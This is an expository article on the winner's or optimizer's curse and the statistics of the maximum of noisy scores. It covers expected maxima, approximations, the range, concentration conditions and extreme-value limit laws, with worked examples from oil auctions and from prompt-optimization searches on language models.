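# The maximum of many noisy scores: whether it concentrates, and how far it overstates the winner

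## Why the best-scoring candidate disappoints

When someone measures several options imperfectly and keeps the one that scores best, that option usually turns out to be worse than its score. Economists who study auctions call this the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. It can arise wherever people choose from a ranked list, such as when a foundation ranks charities by estimated benefit, or when an engineer tries fifty prompts on a language model and keeps the one with the highest test score. Even if each option's score is right on average, the top score will be too high on average.

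### Scores, true values and noise

Call each option a candidate. Its true value is what it is really worth on the goal that matters, and its score is the value that somebody measured. The difference between the two is noise:

score = true value + noise, or Sᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ for candidate i.

The noise averages zero for every candidate, whatever the true values are, so the average of many independent scores of the same candidate would approach its true value, μᵢ. Statisticians call such scores unbiased. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, measures its typical size.

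In many decisions, nobody ever observes a candidate's true value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, treat it as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A $50,000 consulting study might produce a score for a candidate whose true value would cost millions to work out. When outcomes are uncertain, the true value is itself an average over what might happen, so a candidate with an excellent true value can still have a bad year.

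The winner is the candidate with the highest score, which may not be the best candidate. The winner's inflation is its score minus its true value. This inflation tends to be positive, which is called the winner's curse.

### Three candidates worth nothing

Suppose there are only two candidates, both worth 0, and each score is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, independently of the other. The top score is +1 in three of the four equally likely combinations, because at least one score is too high. It is −1 in the fourth, where both are too low. The top score therefore averages (3 × 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, although each score alone averages 0.

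Smith and Winkler's best-known example has three candidates, all worth exactly 0, whose scores contain independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the example and works through the mathematics. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, but the winner is still worth 0, so anyone who believes the top score will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. This error is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, σ. On a test where σ is 10 points, the winner of three equally good candidates scores 8.5 points too high on average. The expected maximum, written κ₃ for three candidates, grows with the number of candidates and reaches 1.54 for ten.

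Equal candidates are in a sense the worst case, since even perfect scores could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler therefore also set the three true values to −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same noise. Their original inflation figures for this case were wrong because of a simulation error. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in a correction to the paper, but the old figures still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

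| Gap between neighbouring true values (Δ) | Average inflation, as first printed | Average inflation, corrected | Chance that the best candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Under the corrected figures, a gap of one standard deviation of noise removes little more than a third of the inflation, compared with about three quarters under the old figures.

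### Why unbiased scores give a biased winner

The proof takes a few lines and does not depend on the normal distribution. Let b be the candidate with the highest true value and w the winner. The winner has the highest score, so S_w is never less than S_b. Taking averages, and using the fact that b's score is unbiased,

E[S_w] ≥ E[S_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_w].

The last inequality holds because no candidate is worth more than b. The winner's score is therefore on average at least as high as the winner's true value.

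The true values determine the best candidate, b, before anyone sees a score, so the noise in b's score averages zero. The noise in the top scorer's score does not average zero, because it helped decide which candidate would be the top scorer, w. Any candidate chosen in advance has an unbiased score, and the maximum is on average at least as high as that score. If there is any chance that another candidate outscores b, average inflation is above zero.

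Rearranging the same terms splits the inflation in two:

average inflation = E[S_w − S_b] + E[μ_b − μ_w].

The term on the right is the value the chooser loses by sometimes picking the wrong candidate. The other term is the amount by which the top score exceeds the score of the truly best candidate. In the example with Δ = 1, the winner's score averages 1.22 and its true value averages 0.68, while the best candidate is worth 1. The inflation of 0.54 is the sum of 0.22 in excess score and 0.32 in lost value.

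A candidate drawn at random from those three would be worth 0 on average, so taking the top scorer was still a good decision, even though the forecast was wrong. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, emphasizes that a naive estimate of what decisions will bring is too optimistic even if the decisions are good. Its example is a decision tree in which someone first learns which of several groups a case belongs to and then picks the better-looking of two options for that group. Averaging over the groups does not remove the error. If a hospital chose between two equally good treatments in each of a hundred patient groups, with independent normal noise in every estimate, the chosen treatment's estimate in each group would be too high by 0.56σ on average, and so would the average over all hundred.

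### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea came from the oil industry. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco) published the article on competitive bidding that gave the winner's curse its name. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which Arco bought everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years.

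Thaler (1988) explains the idea in *The Winner's Curse*, a column that brought it to a wide audience of economists. In his example, several companies bid for the drilling rights to one tract, which is worth the same to all of them. Each company has an estimate from its own experts, and the estimates are unbiased but vary widely. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner's experts are likely to have guessed too high.

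The evidence that oil companies lost money this way is mixed. Thaler cites a 1983 analysis by Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, which found an average loss of $192,128 per lease at a 12.5% discount rate; 62% of the leases were dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau reanalysed the same sales in 1987 with different assumptions about prices and discounting. They found that the firms would have made a profit, though 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) examined federal lease auctions from 1954 to 1970 and concluded that bidders were aware of the curse and largely bid in line with theory. The oil leases therefore illustrate the mechanism well, but they are weak evidence that experienced bidders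 keep overbidding because of it.

Inexperienced bidders are prone to the winner's curse. Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students at Boston University. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying. The winning bid still averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions, so winners lost $2.01 on average.

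The effect also occurs outside auctions. In 1984 Harrison and March described "post-decision surprise", in which people who choose among many options, or under great uncertainty, get worse results on average than they expected. Thaler gives the example of a department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better its eventual choice will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations. A decade before Harrison and March, Brown had made a similar point about capital projects. If a firm considers many projects and selects a few, the revenues of those few will tend to fall below projection, even when the projections are unbiased across the full set. In 2006 Smith and Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse", proved it in general, and gave a Bayesian method for correcting the scores. They argued that their own profession did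 not understand the effect well, and that it might explain some of decision makers' scepticism about analysts' results.

### The bidder's problem and the chooser's problem

In the oil auction, many people estimate the value of one thing and each sees only their own estimate, whereas in Smith and Winkler's setting one person estimates the values of many things and sees every score. If all the candidates are equally good, the maximum behaves the same way in both, because n noisy readings of one number are statistically like one noisy reading of each of n equal numbers. But the two situations differ in what can go wrong and what can be done about it.

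Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. The winning bidder may pay more than the item is worth, or may make a smaller profit than expected. Someone choosing without rivals faces something like the second, milder form, because the chosen candidate may be well worth having and still fall short of its score.

An extra rival gives a bidder a reason to bid higher, because there is one more bid to beat, and a reason to bid lower, because beating more people makes it more likely that the winner's estimate was too high. Fully rational bidders avoid the winner's curse by asking in advance what the object would be worth given that they had won it. In Michigan Public's *How to avoid 'The Winner's Curse'* (2025), Thaler reduces this to "if I win the auction, will I be happy?" A chooser can ask an equivalent question about whichever candidate comes top. The top score stays inflated however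 rational the chooser is, but asking the question changes how much of it the chooser believes.

### Scores that stand in for the goal

So far the error in a score has been noise that averages zero for every candidate. But the score is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and then the gap between the two can be systematic. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, concerns this case. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Its example is IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Paying this way makes the number of lines an even worse measure of productivity than it was before.

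Both problems occur together in work on language models. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers to the same request from a language model and shows the user the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is trained to score answers, and its scores are a noisy proxy for the answers' real quality.

### The distribution of the top score

One formula underlies most of the theory of maxima. Suppose n scores are independent and share a distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that a single score is at most x. The highest score is at most x exactly when every score is, and independence allows the n probabilities to be multiplied:

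P(highest score ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ.

For scores with a smooth distribution, like the normal, "at most x" and "below x" have the same probability.

In the three-candidate example, a single score is below 0 with probability ½, so all three are below 0 with probability ⅛, and the winner's score is too high in the other seven cases out of eight. A single score exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, while the highest of three exceeds 1 about 40% of the time (1 − 0.841³). Differentiating the formula gives the density of the maximum, nF(x)ⁿ⁻¹f(x), where f is the density of one score. Averaging x over that density for n = 3 gives the 0.85.

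If the scores are independent but have different distributions, the probability that the highest is at most x is F₁(x)F₂(x)…Fₙ(x) instead of F(x)ⁿ. In an example from Arbital, five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, with a standard deviation of $100. The highest score among the good five averages about $12.30. One bad action scores below that with probability 0.63, and all five do so with probability 0.63⁵, or about 0.10. Roughly nine times in ten, then, the highest score belongs to an action that loses $20. Choosing the highest score is therefore a bad decision here, whereas with equally noisy scores only the forecast suffers.

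The formula also helps distinguish three things that people easily confuse: how high the top score will be, how much it will vary across repetitions with fresh noise, and how good the winner really is. With three candidates whose true value is 0 and standard normal noise, the top score averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.75. With a hundred such candidates, the average rises to 2.51 and the standard deviation falls to 0.43, but the winner's true value is still 0.

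We can use F(x)ⁿ to calculate how high the top score tends to be and how much it varies, but not how good the winner is, because F describes the scores without showing how much of their spread is noise. Suppose the scores in two pools of candidates both follow the standard normal distribution. In the first pool, every candidate is worth 0 and the scores differ only through noise. In the second, the scores are exact, so they differ because the candidates do. If we draw three candidates from either pool, the top score averages 0.85, but the winner's true worth is 0 in the first pool and averages 0.85 in the second.

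## Working out how high the best score would be from noise alone

A useful first step in judging a winner is to work out how high the top score would have been if every candidate were equally good. With normal noise, the answer is

average top score = μ + κₙσ,

where μ is the true value that all the candidates share and κₙ is the average of the largest of n independent standard normal draws. The figure of about $12.30 for Arbital's five good actions comes from this formula, with κ₅ = 1.163.

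The average inflation is also at most κₙσ when the candidates are not equally good. The winner's inflation is the noise in its own score, which cannot exceed the largest noise among all n scores, and that largest noise averages κₙσ. Real differences between candidates can therefore only lower the average inflation, as they did in Smith and Winkler's corrected figures.

### The expected maximum for normal noise

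Averaging x over the density of the maximum, nF(x)ⁿ⁻¹f(x), gives κₙ as an integral:

κₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

taken over all x. Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The n and the φ(x) account for one of the draws landing at x, and the power of Φ for the other n − 1 landing below it.

The integral has an exact solution only for small n. For two draws, its value is 1/√π, or about 0.564. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives a few lines of Python that evaluate it numerically for larger n, and Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values to ten decimal places for every n up to 200. The table below compares κₙ with a common shortcut and a better approximation.

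| Candidates (n) | κₙ | √(2 ln n) | Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 4.85 |

The expected maximum grows slowly. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97σ to the average top score, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 0.73σ. The top score in a single search can differ quite a bit from the average. Grossmann calculates that the highest of 1,000 standard normal draws falls between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95% of cases.

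### Why the common shortcut is too high

Many papers replace κₙ with √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is really an upper bound. Su (2025), in *Asymptotic Estimate for the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*, sets out a short proof. Let M be the largest of the draws Z₁, …, Zₙ, and let t be any positive number. The exponential function curves upward, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality):

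exp(tκₙ) ≤ E[exp(tM)].

Now exp(tM) is simply the largest of the n numbers exp(tZ₁), …, exp(tZₙ). All of them are positive, so the largest is smaller than their sum. Each has average exp(t²/2), which gives

E[exp(tM)] ≤ n exp(t²/2).

Combining the two inequalities, taking logarithms and dividing by t leaves

κₙ ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2.

This holds for every positive t, so we can choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is t = √(2 ln n), which makes the right-hand side √(2 ln n) as well. We never assumed that the draws are independent, so the bound also holds for correlated scores.

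The proof loses accuracy when it replaces the largest of the n numbers with their sum. At n = 4 the bound is 1.67 and the true figure is 1.03, an overestimate of 62%. The overestimate falls to 31% at n = 20 and 21% at n = 100. The ratio of the bound to the true figure tends to 1, but extremely slowly. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives a figure of 6.09 for n = 1 billion, compared with 6.44 from the bound, and recommends against using the bound unless n is "fantastically large".

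Su also offers a refinement, √(2 ln(n/√(2π))). At n = 4,096 it gives 3.85, compared with 4.08 from the cruder formula and about 3.63 in simulation. It isn't useful with very few candidates, and at n = 2 the quantity under the outer square root is negative.

Overestimating the best score from noise alone makes people more sceptical of a winner, but it also leads them to dismiss real improvements as noise. DasGupta and colleagues simulated 10,000 readings, 60 of which contained a real signal about three standard deviations high. On average, they detected 6.17 of the 60 signals when they ignored every reading below √(2 ln n), and 13.64 when they used a lower cutoff, set near the median of the largest of 10,000 noise readings. The lower cutoff also produced somewhat more false alarms.

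### Better approximations from normal quantiles

A more accurate method applies Φ to each standard normal draw, which gives a result equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The n results cut that interval into n + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, so the highest result averages n/(n + 1). Su converts this average back to the normal scale and estimates κₙ as Φ⁻¹(n/(n + 1)), the value that a fraction n/(n + 1) of normal draws fall below.

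This simple version is too low. For 20 candidates it gives 1.67 instead of 1.87, because Φ⁻¹ rises more and more steeply near 1, and an unusually high draw raises the average by more than an unusually low one reduces it. In 1958 Blom corrected for this by adjusting the fraction:

κₙ ≈ Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25)).

Any spreadsheet with an inverse normal function can compute Blom's formula, which stays within 0.03 of the exact value in the table above. Gwern also gives Elfving's version, which replaces Blom's 0.375 with π/8 (making the denominator n + 1 − π/4) and is more accurate from about n = 48. For very large n, DasGupta and colleagues prefer Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.5615/n), which gives 4.87 for a million draws. At n = 4, however, it gives 1.08, which is less accurate than Blom's value.

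*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula that doesn't need an inverse normal function, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, intended for n from 2 to 100 million. It equals 1.04 for n = 4, 1.87 for n = 20 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The choice among these formulas rarely matters in practice, because a 10% error in σ changes κ₂₀σ by about 0.19σ, far more than the error from any of the formulas.

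### Noise that is not normal

When the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected top score from n draws is n/(n + 1), the same quantity used earlier as a step towards κₙ. As n grows, the top score approaches 1, which it can never exceed.

Exponential noise has no ceiling. Imagine n machines whose lifetimes are independent and exponential, with an average of one year. With n machines running, the first failure comes after 1/n years on average. An exponential lifetime has no memory, so the surviving machines are as good as new, and the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1) years. The last machine to fail adds a full year. The longest lifetime therefore averages

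1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which for large n is close to ln n + 0.577.

To compare these shapes, we can shift and rescale each one to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average maximum is then √3(n − 1)/(n + 1) for uniform noise and the harmonic sum minus 1 for exponential noise.

| Candidates (n) | Uniform | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 1.57 | 1.87 | 2.60 |
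| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.73 | 4.86 | 13.39 |

The shape of the noise hardly matters with four candidates, but with a million, the best score expected from noise alone depends almost entirely on how quickly extreme errors become rare, which can't be determined from the standard deviation alone. Accuracy on a test of a hundred questions is an average over many items, so its noise is close to normal, and κₙ is a reasonable choice for comparing a few dozen prompts.

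Someone who knows σ but not the shape of the noise can use a bound from Gwern's list, (n − 1)/√(2n − 1). It holds for independent noise of any shape, provided that every candidate's noise has the same distribution. It gives 1.13 for four candidates and 3.04 for 20. Up to n = 11 it is lower than √(2 ln n), even though it does not require normal noise.

### Twenty edits tested on fifty problems

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) did this kind of calculation for real searches in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning Models*. They tested two programs that try to improve a language model's results by changing only the text it reads. GEPA rewrites the prompt after another model reviews the mistakes. SkillOpt edits an instruction document placed before each task, and accepts an edit only if it beats the best score so far on a fixed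 set of items.

In one run, SkillOpt tried 20 edits for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and scored each on the same 50 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. An edit's apparent gain is its average score minus that of the starting text. From problem to problem, the difference between the two had a standard deviation of 0.240, so the noise in the average gain was

σ = 0.240/√50 = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points.

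The researchers multiplied this by √(2 ln 20), or 2.45, to get an expected gain of about 8.3 points from the best of 20 useless edits. Using κ₂₀ = 1.87 instead gives 6.3 points. They also ran a simulation that does not assume normal noise. They centred the observed differences on zero, flipped their signs at random, kept the best of 20 simulated edits, and repeated this 20,000 times. The median best gain was 6.2 points, close to the κ₂₀ figure.

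SkillOpt gained 6.0 points on those 50 problems, from 78% to 84%. That is close to the 6.3 points expected from luck alone when choosing the best of 20 equally good edits. The crude estimate of 8.3 would make the gain look low even for luck. On 250 fresh problems, the gain was 0.4 points.

The same calculation works for the study's other three DeepSeek runs. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. All gains are in points, but the scoring rule differs between runs.

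| Search | Candidates | Items | Estimate from √(2 ln n) | Estimate from κₙ | Simulated median | Observed gain | Gain on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 5.9 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | +6.0 | +4.4 |

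In all four runs, the κₙ estimate is within about 0.1 points of the simulated median, while the shortcut is 1.2 to 2.1 points too high. Only GEPA's gain on MATH-500 clearly exceeded what noise would produce. It was also above the simulation's 95th percentile of 4.9 points, and it was the only gain most of which remained on fresh items.

SkillOpt's gain on HotpotQA, by contrast, is surprisingly small. If 20 independent edits had all been as good as the starting text, with the noise the researchers measured, the chance of the best one gaining less than 0.8 points would have been below one in ten thousand. So the model of equal, independent candidates does not fit this run. Most of the edits may have made the answers worse or changed few of them, or their scores may have risen and fallen together, which lowers the expected maximum. Giummarra and colleagues note that successive edits are correlated,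 and treat the formula as a rough guide, not as a threshold for accepting an edit.

A gain too large to be explained by noise may still not carry over to fresh questions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the score on its 100 HotpotQA selection questions by 15.6 points, but the score on 500 fresh questions fell by 3.2. They had not saved the data needed to simulate the noise in that run. But for 15.6 points to be the expected best of 20 useless edits, the standard deviation of the differences would have to be about 0.84, more than two and a half times the 0.323 in the DeepSeek run on the same benchmark. Picking the luckiest of 20 useless edits is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

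### The range of the scores

The calculation so far has needed a baseline, such as the score of the starting text. Using the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest, avoids this. If all the candidates are equally good, their common true value cancels in the subtraction, so the range depends only on the noise and the number of candidates.

To find the distribution of the range, suppose the lowest score is x. The range is at most r exactly when the other n − 1 scores all lie between x and x + r. Any of the n candidates could be the lowest, so

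P(range ≤ r) = n ∫ f(x)[F(x + r) − F(x)]ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

For normal noise this integral has no convenient general solution, but the mean range is easy. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the lowest score averages as far below the true value as the highest averages above it:

average range = 2κₙσ.

Cook's table gives a mean range of 1.128σ for two candidates, 3.078σ for ten and 5.015σ for a hundred. If the noise isn't symmetric, the mean highest and lowest scores have to be calculated separately. For example, the lowest of n exponential draws with mean 1 averages 1/n and the highest averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so their mean range is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1).

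The British statistician L. H. C. Tippett published tables of the mean range of normal samples in 1925, when the integral was still slow to evaluate. The tables also give a quick estimate of σ, which is the observed range divided by 2κₙ. Factory inspectors later used this estimate to monitor product variability from small samples.

In large samples, the highest and lowest scores are nearly independent. For two normal draws their correlation is 0.47, because two draws that are both high raise the maximum and the minimum together, but it falls to about 0.08 for ten draws and 0.04 for 20. The range then behaves almost like the sum of two independent quantities, the distance from the true value up to the maximum and the distance down to the minimum. Gumbel (1947), in *The Distribution of the Range*, built an approximation on this idea and proposed using it for normal samples larger than six.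 His *Probability Tables for the Range* followed two years later. Cox (1948), in *A Note on the Asymptotic Distribution of Range*, compared Gumbel's approximation with a new one of his own and one by Elfving, and found Elfving's the most accurate and Gumbel's the least.

### Using the range to look for real differences

Suppose a developer tests 20 variants of a prompt, each on its own 100 questions, and every variant has a true accuracy of 70%. The noise in one variant's score is

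σ = √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points.

The expected range is 2 × 1.87 × 4.6, or about 17 points. A results table that runs from 61% to 78% may therefore reflect only chance in which questions each variant got. For 20 variants, the range has a standard deviation of about 0.73σ, or 3.3 points here. Noise alone produces a range above 5.01σ, or 23 points, only 5% of the time, so a range that wide would be reasonable evidence that the variants really differ. If all 20 variants answered the same 100 questions, their errors would be correlated and noise alone would usually produce a narrower range.

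The winner's lead over the runner-up is open to a similar check. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the expected value of the r-th highest of n standard normal draws:

n!/((r − 1)!(n − r)!) × ∫ x (1 − Φ(x))ʳ⁻¹ Φ(x)ⁿ⁻ʳ φ(x) dx.

For 20 draws, the second highest averages 1.41, which is 0.46 below the average for the highest. In the example, the top variant would lead the next one by about 2.1 points on average, even though the two are equally good.

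A wide range does not show that the winner is good, because one broken variant could produce one even if the other 19 were identical. The range also doesn't measure how much of the winner's score is real rather than noise.

A range close to 17 points, however, does not show that the variants are equal. Suppose their true accuracies vary normally, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(4.6² + 3²), or about 5.5 points, and their expected range is 20.5 points. This is below the 23-point cutoff, so the check would detect the differences only about one time in four. Yet the best of the 20 variants would truly be better than the average one by a worthwhile 5.6 points.

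The range depends on only two of the scores. Comparing the standard deviation of all 20 with the 4.6 points expected from noise uses more information, but in this example it would still detect the real differences only about one time in three. Testing each variant on more questions helps much more. With 1,000 questions each, noise alone would give an average range of 5.4 points, while the same real differences would widen it to about 12.

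## Checking whether the maximum concentrates

The expected maximum, κₙ, is an average over many imagined searches, so to judge a single search we also need to know how far its top score is likely to stray from κₙ. Adding candidates makes the top score more predictable for some kinds of noise but not for others. To see why, suppose that all n candidates are worth 0, their noise is independent, and n is fixed in advance.

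The top score can be predictable in a relative or an absolute sense. Relative concentration, which probabilists call relative stability, means that the ratio of the top score to some fixed sequence of numbers, aₙ, tends to 1 as n grows. Absolute concentration means that the difference between the top score and aₙ tends to 0, so the spread shrinks in the units of the scores. Relative concentration can occur without absolute concentration. If the top score usually falls between 990 and 1,010 in a small search and between 99,900 and 100,100 in a large one, its typical error has shrunk from 1% to 0.1% but has grown from 10 units to 100.

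A natural choice for aₙ is the level that a single score exceeds with probability 1/n, so on average one of the n scores lies above it. For 1,000 standard normal scores, this level is 3.09. All n scores fall below it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, so it lies slightly below the top score's median.

### Five kinds of noise

The table shows the range containing the middle half of top scores, calculated from F(x)ⁿ. The lognormal scores are exponentials of standard normal draws, and the power-law scores exceed x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. Shifting the noise to average zero would move each range without changing its width.

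| Noise | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.871 to 0.972 | 0.9986 to 0.9997 | 0.9999986 to 0.9999997 |
| Normal | 1.13 to 1.91 | 2.99 to 3.44 | 4.69 to 5.00 |
| Exponential | 2.04 to 3.56 | 6.58 to 8.15 | 13.49 to 15.06 |
| Lognormal | 3.1 to 6.7 | 19.9 to 31.3 | 109 to 148 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 2.8 to 5.9 | 26.9 to 59.0 | 849 to 1,864 |

With uniform noise, the top score approaches its ceiling and its standard deviation falls roughly as 1/n. Any noise with a ceiling eventually behaves similarly, but n may have to be very large. For example, accuracy on a 100-question test cannot exceed 100%, but if every candidate's true accuracy is 70%, a perfect score has probability 0.7¹⁰⁰. It would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ candidates to expect one. Until n is that large, the normal row is a better guide.

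With normal noise, the top score concentrates in both senses, but slowly. Its standard deviation is close to π/√(12 ln n). It falls from 0.59 at n = 10 to 0.43 at n = 100 and 0.35 at n = 1,000, and is still about 0.25 at a million. Halving it requires raising the number of candidates to roughly the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

For exponential noise, the machine example from earlier explains what happens. The longest of n lifetimes is a sum of independent waiting times, and the last surviving machine adds a wait with a standard deviation of one year, however many machines there were at the start. Boucheron and Thomas (2012), in *Concentration Inequalities for Order Statistics*, use this decomposition, due to Alfréd Rényi, to get the variance of the maximum:

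1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n².

The sum tends to π²/6, so the standard deviation approaches 1.28, while the average top score grows like ln n. The spread therefore becomes small relative to the average, but it does not shrink in absolute terms.

The difference between relative and absolute concentration is sharper with lognormal noise. The upper end of the range is 2.2 times the lower end at n = 10, 1.6 times at n = 1,000 and 1.4 times at n = 1,000,000, but the range widens from under 4 to about 40.

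With the power law, even the ratio does not settle. The middle half of top scores runs from about 0.85√n to 1.86√n at every n, with slight differences in very small searches, so the upper end is always about 2.2 times the lower. A larger exponent narrows the range, and at exponent 10 the upper end is only 1.17 times the lower. But that figure doesn't fall with n either, so bigger searches never make the top score more predictable, even in percentage terms.

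### The tail condition behind the table

In 1943 the Soviet mathematician Boris Gnedenko found exactly which kinds of unbounded noise give relative concentration. His condition compares the chance that a score exceeds a high level x with the chance that it exceeds a fixed multiple of x. The maximum concentrates in the relative sense if and only if

P(score > tx)/P(score > x) → 0 as x → ∞, for every t > 1.

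Tails with this property are called rapidly varying. For t = 2, under the power law with exponent 2, a score above x has a 1 in 4 chance of exceeding 2x, at every x. With lognormal noise, a score above 10 exceeds 20 about 13% of the time, but a score above 1,000 exceeds 2,000 only 0.6% of the time. With normal or exponential noise, this chance gets close to zero at much lower scores.

Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, give a short proof that the condition keeps the maximum from running too high. Let δ be a small positive number. The chance that any of the n scores exceeds (1 + δ)aₙ is at most n times the chance that one of them does. Since a single score exceeds aₙ with probability 1/n, this gives

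P(maximum > (1 + δ)aₙ) ≤ P(score > (1 + δ)aₙ)/P(score > aₙ),

and the right-hand side tends to 0 under Gnedenko's condition. In the other direction, the expected number of scores above (1 − δ)aₙ grows without limit, so with independent noise the chance that none gets that far tends to 0.

Gao and Stoev list Student's t-distribution among those whose maximum does not concentrate. This affects the common practice of scoring a prompt by dividing its average gain by an estimated standard error. Suppose an engineer tries each prompt three times and estimates the standard error from those three results. If the individual results are normal, the scores of equally good prompts follow a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose tail is a power law with exponent 2. The maximum of the raw average gains would have concentrated, but dividing by a badly estimated standard error prevents this.

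For absolute concentration, the corresponding condition adds a constant to x instead of multiplying it. *LITE* derives it in the course of work on estimating each option's chance of being the best. As *LITE* (2025) shows for noise with a continuous, unbounded tail, the top score settles within any fixed distance of aₙ exactly when

P(score > x + ε)/P(score > x) → 0, for every ε > 0.

Normal noise passes, because the ratio is roughly exp(−εx). For exponential noise the ratio is exp(−ε) at every x, so it fails.

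The maximum score concentrates relatively exactly when its logarithm concentrates absolutely, because a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Lognormal scores meet this condition because their logarithms are normal, and the maximum of normal scores concentrates absolutely. Power-law scores do not, because their logarithms are exponential, and the maximum of exponential scores does not concentrate absolutely. A foundation that ranks charities by the logarithm of estimated benefit may therefore see a steady top score from one search to the next, while the top estimated benefit, in dollars or lives, varies more as the searches include more charities.

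Relative concentration also describes only one large search at a time. It doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays near 1 as someone keeps adding candidates to the same pool. *The Borel-Cantelli Lemmas for contaminated events, and small maxima* (2017) constructs noise that meets Gnedenko's condition but for which the ratio keeps dipping towards 0, at increasingly rare pool sizes. Such noise has to be specially constructed. With normal noise, the ratio eventually stays near 1 as the pool grows.

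### Three limit laws

The top score can be rescaled by subtracting a suitable centre aₙ and dividing by a suitable scale bₙ. If the distribution of the rescaled score converges as the number of scores n grows, and the limit isn't a single point, then the limit must be one of three types. Ronald Fisher and Tippett identified these types in 1928, and Gnedenko completed the theory in 1943.

| Limit law | P(rescaled maximum ≤ z) | Typical noise |
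|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e⁻ᶻ) | Normal, exponential, lognormal |
| Fréchet | exp(−z⁻ᵅ), for z > 0 | Power law with exponent α |
| Weibull | exp(−(−z)ᵝ), for z < 0 | Bounded, with tail probability shrinking like (distance from the ceiling)ᵝ |

*Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) explains why the limit law can take only three forms. If we split a very large search into k equal blocks, the overall maximum is the largest of the k block maxima. So if the limit law has distribution function G, then G(z)ᵏ must be the same law up to a shift and a change of scale. Only those three forms satisfy this condition for every k.

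The Gumbel law for normal noise takes only a few lines. Far out in the tail, the probability that a standard normal score exceeds x is close to φ(x)/x. Replacing x with aₙ + z/aₙ multiplies that probability by about

exp(−z − z²/(2aₙ²)).

As n grows, so does aₙ, and the second term goes to zero. On average one score lies above aₙ, so about e⁻ᶻ scores lie above aₙ + z/aₙ. The chance that none do is then approximately exp(−e⁻ᶻ).

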